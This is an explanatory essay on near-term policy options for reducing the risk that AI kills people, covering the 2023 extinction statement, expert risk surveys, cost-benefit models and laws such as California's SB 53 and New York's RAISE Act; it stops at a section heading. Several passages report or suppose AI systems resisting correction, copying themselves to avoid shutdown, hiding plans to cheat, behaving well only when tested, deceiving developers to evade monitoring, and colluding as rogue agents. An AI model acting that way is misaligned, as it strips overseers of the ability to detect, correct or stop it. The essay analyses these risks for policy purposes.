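# Near-term policy options for reducing the risk that AI kills people

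## The 2023 statement on extinction risk and the first policy proposals

Policies to reduce the risk that AI kills people range from rules on how companies test their models to limits on the computer chips that train them. Some aim to prevent attacks and accidents that would kill dozens or thousands of people, while others address the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone. That second possibility had little standing in politics until 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by several hundred scientists, executives and public figures. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as it is for other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

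Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list of signatories. They were the two most cited computer scientists, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and had shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. More than 100 professors of AI signed, some of them at Chinese universities. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives. Meta's leaders did not sign. The best-known absentee was Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, as Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

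The sentence treats preventing extinction from AI as a priority in the same class as work on pandemics and nuclear war, dangers that governments already spend money on and negotiate with one another about. It does not equate the dangers themselves, so someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% could both sign. It gives no probability or date, does not describe how AI would kill anyone, and names no policies.

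The omissions were deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the aim was to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. An open letter of March 2023 had asked for a six-month pause on the largest models, and few people at the leading companies had signed it. Leaving out specific policies helped the Center build a broader coalition, but it gave governments persuaded by the statement no guidance on what to do.

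### Basic terms

Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies, for instance from an engineered virus. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm short of extinction, such as a nerve-agent attack that kills several thousand people. Legislators write laws to address catastrophic risk and set their own thresholds for it, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They hope that measures that prevent these smaller disasters also make extinction less likely.

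A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in the spring of 2023 but had long stopped being one by 2026. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, lawmakers have often used training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and California's SB 53, a law on AI transparency, both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union's AI Act set it at 10²⁵.

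Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. For example, a terrorist group could use a model to help make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct or stop. For example, a system could copy itself onto outside computers and keep running after its developer tried to switch it off.

A near-term option is a measure that a government could adopt using existing kinds of institutions and that would take effect within about two years. One example is a legal duty to report serious AI accidents to an existing agency. A world authority with its own inspectors probably does not qualify, because it would need a treaty that many countries would have to ratify.

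### Three routes to mass death

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's website listed eight categories of AI danger, including AI-designed chemical weapons, personalised disinformation and human dependence on machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). A month later the Center's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) used four: malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs. Several of these dangers would not kill people directly. A race between companies, for example, may push one of them to release a system that it has barely tested. Three routes matter most to the narrower question of how AI could kill very many people.

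In a typical misuse case, a person or group that wants to kill but lacks the skill gets access to a capable model by paying for it, stealing it or downloading it. The model supplies knowledge or labour they would otherwise need from experts. They still have to obtain materials, make the weapon work and release it, and the harm then depends on how fast others respond. Biology worries people most here because a pathogen, unlike a chemical weapon, spreads on its own. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, told the *New York Times* that it was hard to see how to keep bad actors from using the technology for bad ends.

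Loss of control can happen without anyone having bad intentions. A developer trains a system whose goals differ from the intended ones and does not detect the difference in testing. Because the system is useful, the company or its customers then give it money, computing power or authority over other machines. If the system is capable enough, it can pursue its own goal and resist correction, and people die either because they stand in its way or because it uses up what they need to live. This route leads most directly to extinction, since such a system would have no reason to stop at a partial disaster, but it is also the most speculative. Roose observed in 2023 that researchers who predicted disruption on this scale sometimes did not explain how it would happen.

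The third route is the military use of AI. Commanders let software detect attacks, choose targets or recommend a response, partly because they fear that an opponent's software will be faster. This makes it less likely that a sceptical human will question a false alarm or a misread signal. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. Software doing his job might have passed the warning on as fact. Such a failure doesn't require a great advance in AI. Rules for AI developers barely affect military systems, because governments rather than companies operate them.

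Each route involves several steps, and a policy works, if it works at all, by preventing a particular step or making it harder. Better security at AI companies makes models harder to steal, which helps against misuse but does little about a system that its developer has misjudged. Tests before release could help with both. Screening orders of synthetic DNA applies at a later step and would help even if the attacker already had a capable model, but it is useless against a false missile warning. The merits of a proposal therefore depend on which route one thinks is most likely, and the signatories of the statement had not agreed on that.

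### The first policy lists

In a blog post a week before the statement, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders called for cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, Roose reported. Altman had also backed government licences for makers of the most advanced models.

Within days, the Center for AI Safety followed with a one-page paper, *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. Its three proposals were all borrowed from people whose main concern was the harm AI was already doing. Two came from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The first concerned legal liability and would stop developers from using a standard disclaimer to shift all responsibility onto the smaller firms that build products on their models. The second would have regulators scrutinize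 general-purpose models throughout their development, including the data that goes into them, instead of only when they are put to use. The third, from the draft EU AI Act, would require human oversight, meaning that a person must be able to step in and override a system's decision.

The Center chose these proposals partly to show that people worried about extinction and people worried about bias or misinformation could support the same laws. But the page offers little to prevent mass death. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to spend more on safety, whether the harm is small or large. The case for override is weaker, because it assumes that a person has time to notice a problem and that the system obeys, and a system that is out of control does not, by definition. The Center argued that closer oversight of training data would also slow the "dangerous pace" of research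 into AI capabilities, a much more contentious aim than fairness. It called the list incomplete and promised recommendations on future systems.

A fuller list already existed. Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, and sat on Anthropic's board without holding shares. Six weeks before the statement, Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, set out measures that he guessed would reduce existential risk. He gave them in no particular order. They fall into families according to the link on which they act:

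| Family | Muehlhauser's ideas | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Mandatory reports of certain AI incidents, many of them confidential | Show regulators near misses before a worse event |
| Testing and audit | Strict safety tests for frontier models, some by an independent auditor | Find a dangerous ability or behaviour |
| Permission and shutdown | A licence to develop a frontier model; means to shut down large computing clusters quickly | Prevent a dangerous training run, or end one |
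| Liability | Clearer responsibility of developers for concrete harm, including harm from poor security | Give developers a financial reason for care |
| Chips and data centres | Security features on advanced chips; tracking of chips and licences for large clusters | Reveal and limit who can train a frontier model |
| Containment of models | Export controls on frontier models; strict information security; public funding for security research | Keep models from thieves and hostile users |
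| Safety research and cooperation | Public funding for specific kinds of safety research; an antitrust exemption for joint safety work | Improve the methods for understanding and correcting models |

Several of these proposals depend on one another. Muehlhauser argued that security rules for frontier models are hard to apply unless the government knows who is building the models. Licensing is partly meant to provide that information, but it does little if a developer can train on undeclared computers, so the proposals also include tracking chips. The proposal for an emergency shutdown included a power cutoff switch with no network connection. As far as Muehlhauser knew, most data centres had no such switch, and the lack of one had made a fire at a data centre in Strasbourg worse.

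He cautioned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might turn out to do net harm, and that none was detailed enough to put into effect at once. Research funding, for example, could backfire if officials described its purpose loosely and the money went into making models more capable. He thought global regulation was necessary but left it out because he had seen no proposal that looked both feasible and effective. He expected the United States to move first and persuade others to follow. He also left out laws whose only benefit would be to slow AI down, because he thought it more important to be able to slow it later, in the most dangerous period, than to slow it in 2023.

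Neither list included any limit on AI in nuclear command or defences for the public, such as faster vaccine production. Both were written with developers in mind, so they mostly concern misuse and loss of control.

### From pledges to draft laws, May 2023 to December 2026

The first official reactions were cautious. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. The White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction a few months earlier, but a new federal research plan called for work on existential risk. Seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House that July. In October, Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President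 Trump revoked it in January 2025. Binding rules came mainly from elsewhere, notably the EU and California.

Federal policy shifted in the summer of 2026. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Compliance was voluntary, and the order gave officials no authority to block a launch. On 23 July Lieu, the congressman who had signed the 2023 statement, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the means to shut them down, as Muehlhauser had proposed. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

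By September the warnings had become an argument for legislation in Congress. In the post *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), the Democratic senator from California, cited experts, industry executives and that year's incidents with "rogue collusive AI agents" as reasons to legislate. The administration still preferred pledges. On 29 September six companies, this time including Meta, signed a White House accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The signatories later agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

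Three bills that were before Congress or in draft in early December would let the federal government block a dangerous model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months.

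## Whether expert warnings justify acting now

The 2023 statement records an opinion, and several steps separate that opinion from a law. Someone who shares the signatories' fear can still oppose every bill before Congress, for example because the bills would not work. Written out in full, the argument for acting now has five premises:

1. Many well-placed experts judge the risk real.
2. Their judgement is evidence.
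3. The loss would be so large that even a small probability of it matters.
4. Some available measures would lower the risk at acceptable cost.
5. Waiting for certainty would cost more than acting.

### What AI experts believe about the risk

Signatures cannot show how common a view is, because nobody counts the people who declined to sign. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023, they wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

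| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% to human extinction or disempowerment. Many of them were still optimistic, since 68% of all respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The figures also cover more than deaths, because the questions did not separate extinction from disempowerment. Disempowerment includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

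Those answers are now three years old. The newest comparable forecasts come from a panel of 339 experts that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set up to collect precise predictions every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The estimates depended heavily on the speed of AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). If AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

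The panel thought a smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates over a shorter period. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democratic institutions. An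 expert who expected nothing worse than ruinous cyberattacks could therefore give a high estimate, so the study is a poor guide to the chance of mass death.

Researchers mention extinction much less when they describe their worries in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a large survey asked them to do so, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and it was not among the ten most common concerns. This is compatible with the results of Grace and colleagues, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

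The nearest thing to an official scientific assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio wrote it, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). The experts reported growing experimental evidence that models can tell a test from real use and learn to hide their plans to cheat. But they judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether and how such abilities would develop into loss of control, and recommended no policies. The report came out in February 2026, too early to cover the incidents with AI agents that Senator Schiff cited in September.

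Many experts think the risk is too large to dismiss, though few of them expect the catastrophe to happen.

### Whether their judgement is evidence

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei run companies that sell the technology they warned about. Warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power, and it may bring rules that only large companies can afford to follow. These interests are a good reason to discount the executives' signatures, but they don't explain the signatures of the professors, most of whom presumably had no AI company to promote, or Hinton's departure from Google. Academics also have interests, such as research grants and public attention, but a researcher gains neither by giving a high number in a survey.

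Selection bias is a more serious problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of around 50% to nearly the same question that Grace and colleagues had asked, ten times the median in their survey. That larger survey may have a milder form of the same bias. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take it after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

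In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace answered that the invitation had mentioned only the future of AI progress and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman machines gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. Campaigners therefore probably did not create the result. But some of the answers behind that median also came from people who had hardly considered the question, and who may have used 5% to mean "unlikely".

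The answers also depend on the wording of the question. The median probability given for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more probable. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of the odds of other rare events.

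The most eminent experts also disagree openly. LeCun has long argued that systems like today's chatbots cannot reach human-level intelligence and that engineers would design their successors to be controllable. Part of the disagreement may arise because some experts know the arguments better than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about core ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned. Studying the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may be the ones who study them. Unfamiliarity does not explain LeCun's position, since he knows the arguments well.

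Disagreement among experts should lower a reader's estimate of the risk, but by less than one might expect. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 90% chance that LeCun is right and the risk is zero, and a 10% chance that Hinton and Bengio are right and the risk is 10%. Her overall estimate is then 0.1 × 10%, or 1%. To lower it to one in a million, she would have to be 99.999% certain that Hinton and Bengio are wrong.

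The weak point in that sum is the 10%, which Narayanan and Kapoor criticize in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Forecasters can defend a probability with past cases, a theory or a record of good forecasts, but they argue that none of these is available for extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing like losing control of a superintelligent machine has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because physics links them to the thousands of small impacts already on record, but no comparable theory covers technical progress and how governments respond to it.

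That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, at least a hundred times what the least worried quarter of superforecasters gave.

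Past accuracy cannot show which forecasters to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart reliably. Someone who rates every one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred could therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of such estimates, since it could not justify them to citizens who reasonably disagree.

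Grace replies that policy always rests on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are better than the unspoken guesses of the official who has to decide. Governments already prepare for nuclear war and engineered pandemics without an agreed probability for either. Unreliable estimates can also be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a fair rule for a ban on training large models, but it is a much weaker objection to a duty to report accidents, which barely limits anyone's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

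They also see value in forecasts of nearer events, which can be checked, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Experts disagree widely about these events too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Experts have also tended to move their forecasts earlier. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, and the date by which respondents expected AI to manage them moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. These revisions don't show whether the forecasts are accurate, and experts could misjudge the speed of progress without misjudging its danger. But the 2026 panel thought rapid progress far more dangerous than slow progress,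 so anyone who comes to expect faster progress has some reason to raise their estimate of the risk.

Expert judgement is therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk, but better evidence that it should not be treated as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection defeats the case for any policy that would be justified if the risk were 5% but not if it were 0.05%. The number of such policies depends on what they cost and what a life is worth.

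### What a small probability of mass death is worth

American agencies that write safety rules value a statistical life at about $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any particular person. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. By the same arithmetic, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 (0.01 × $10 million) to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head, about $85,000.

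The sum looks impossible to pay because it reflects the value of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years, but is set against a single year's income. If the 1% risk is spread over 20 years, the payment is $5,000 a year, about 6% of output per person.

The 2026 panel's forecasts imply smaller sums. Under its slow-progress forecast, an average person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 2030 is at least 0.08% × 10%, or 0.008%, and removing that risk would be worth $800 to that person. Under its rapid-progress forecast, the chance is at least 0.1%, and removing it would be worth $10,000. Across roughly 340 million Americans, the totals are about $270 billion and $3.4 trillion.

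These are the values of removing the danger completely, which no one knows how to do. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked how much a country should spend when money removes only part of it. In his model a typical person divides income between consumption and safety, and a single extinction risk comes due at the end of the period. The best division satisfies

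s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the extinction risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of remaining life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Consumption per American was about $56,000 in 2023, so valuing a life at $10 million gives a V of about 180. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, and the country should spend a little under 2% of its income.

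That is a rough lower bound, because Jones thinks η is probably higher. For his main result he assumed a 1% risk over ten years, half of which no amount of money could remove. Spending an entire year's GDP on safety would eliminate half of the rest. On these assumptions the best course is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the whole decade, and the reward is a fall in the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer varies with the assumptions:

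| Change from the baseline | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

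Jones uses Covid-19 to check whether such shares are absurd. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%.

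In the model, the best safety budget is often zero because spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar does more good on safety than on consumption. Jones tests this by multiplying the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate by the number of years and by the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, the country should spend nothing. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending is five times less effective, the result falls to 0.6 and the best budget drops from 15.8% of GDP to zero. The best budget also drops to zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

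Two people who agree on the value of life can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how well spending on safety reduces the risk. Jones had no measurements of this effect and used a wide range of guesses. He also took the development of AI as given, so his model leaves out the downsides of slowing it down. In an earlier paper, he found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality from other causes. His 2025 results support spending on safety much more directly than they support delaying AI.

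Of the figures above, only those in the last row of the table give any weight to people not yet born. Some writers argue that extinction would destroy so many future lives that almost any sacrifice to prevent it is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this argument to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree that a democratic government cannot use an argument that would demand extreme sacrifices of its own citizens. They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

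### Whether available measures would help

The same arithmetic gives a break-even point for a single measure. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A rule that costs the country $1 billion therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by one in 3.4 million.

Supporters of almost any proposal could claim that it would reduce the risk by one in 3.4 million, and no one could check, because no method can distinguish a reduction that small from no reduction or a small increase. A regulation might increase the risk, for instance, by driving research to a country with weaker rules or leading companies to hide accidents. So policymakers can't use the calculation alone to choose between policies. It does show that cost is seldom a good reason to reject a cheap measure, provided there is a credible account of which step towards disaster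 the measure would block and why it wouldn't make another step easier.

There is little evidence that any measure would lower the risk, and most of it is also expert judgement. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to repeat its estimates for a world that had adopted "pragmatic mitigations". The number of risks with more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe fell from 18 to five. Those five included dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, the two categories most closely connected with mass death. The participants apparently expected moderate policies to help least with the gravest risks, and they thought all 24 risks would still have more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophe.

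Even experts who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about what to do. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But when asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower than at present, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. Politicians can therefore cite expert opinion in support of more safety research, but not in support of a slowdown. Knowing how to train a neural network also gives no special insight into whether an inspection regime or a liability law would work.

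Acting now on expert warnings is easiest to defend when the measures are cheap, reversible and of some use even if AI never threatens to kill anyone. Better security at AI companies, for example, also protects them from ordinary theft. Restricting development is harder to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would probably increase the risk of extinction, but that is also a prediction about an unprecedented event, and nothing in their argument makes it more trustworthy than the forecasts they reject.

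### The cost of waiting for better evidence

Waiting has advantages. A law written too early may address the wrong danger, and legislators seldom return to correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists basic questions that further research might answer, such as how capable a model must be before safeguards should be compulsory. A smaller disaster might also provide the proof that is now missing. Some members of the 2026 panel thought a catastrophe on the scale of 10% of humanity was unlikely because they expected warning events to lead governments to act first.

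But a warning may not come in time. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if one happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. That implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035. A government that waits for such an event will probably still be waiting in 2035, when AI may be far more capable. Test results may also be harder to interpret by then, because a model that can recognise a test can behave well only while it is being tested.

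Legislation is slow as well. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its power to restrict general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, more than five years later. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act at the beginning of 2027, most of its measures would start in the middle of 2028. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date was thirteen years earlier than the one from a similar survey in 2022. It is unsafe to plan to start legislating a few years before such machines arrive, because estimates of when they will arrive can change by thirteen years in little more than a year.

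Governments can sometimes act much faster than this. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. The government used an export-control directive, so it needed no new statute. This helps the case for waiting, since officials need not settle every rule years in advance. But the example supports waiting only where officials already have the legal power to act and know enough to use it, and this order came after the models' release. The panel gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030.

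The case for waiting therefore depends on the measure. Another year of evidence could be very valuable before a ban or a long pause, because these measures are highly disruptive and a mistake would be hard to undo. Delaying accident reports and tests of new models makes much less sense, because they produce the evidence that a cautious government is waiting for. Emergency powers fall between the two. They impose little burden until an official uses them, but a legislature cannot create them in the week they are needed.

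## Published safety plans and mandatory incident reports

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious accidents and explain how they manage severe risks. Unlike the White House accord, these laws are binding. But a developer can satisfy a pure transparency rule and still release a dangerous model, as long as it publishes the required documents and they are accurate. A testing rule, by contrast, requires someone to examine the model, and an approval rule lets a government keep it off the market. California's law goes slightly further than pure transparency because it also requires large developers to follow the plans they publish, though each developer still decides what its plan contains.

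### How disclosure could prevent deaths

Disclosure can save lives by warning people in time. If a model escapes from one company's test environment through a flaw in widely used software, other developers who hear about it can fix the same flaw, and officials can alert whoever the model might attack next. Warnings could also help against misuse. A company that catches a customer trying to design a pathogen can help its competitors recognise that customer.

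Published plans also let outsiders check whether a company does what it said it would. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's transparency law, SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's published plan called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said the company did not appear to have put them in place before releasing one such model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

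Employees may notice a danger long before anyone else, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. If an employee sues and shows that a warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have done the same without the warning. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such warnings.

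SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only an "employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Legislators narrowed the group in late amendments, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work probably has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

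Published safety plans and incident reports reduce risk only if someone who receives the information acts on it. They also do little about military AI, since SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

### What the laws require

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models above its compute threshold, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside assessors and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. If the company changes the framework materially, it must publish the new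 version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. An earlier version set the cut-off at 100 people and would have required outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly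 committee analysis.

Companies do not have to report every catastrophic risk they find. They have to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
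- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

If someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one, a single injury can be enough to require a report, so the cut-off of 50 people does not apply to every incident. But only deception is reportable before any harm has occurred.

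The developer must report an incident to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

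New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it reserves its main duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws also match in their definition of catastrophic risk and their requirements for frameworks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York's deadline for incident reports is 72 hours, much shorter than California's, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. But a report can be very brief. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists its contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model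 internally. Illinois has adopted the same definition of an incident and also requires audits.

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model above a compute threshold, lower than the one above, has such risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. That is a much lower bar than $1 billion in damage. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to investigate developers and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales.

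### The Hugging Face break-in

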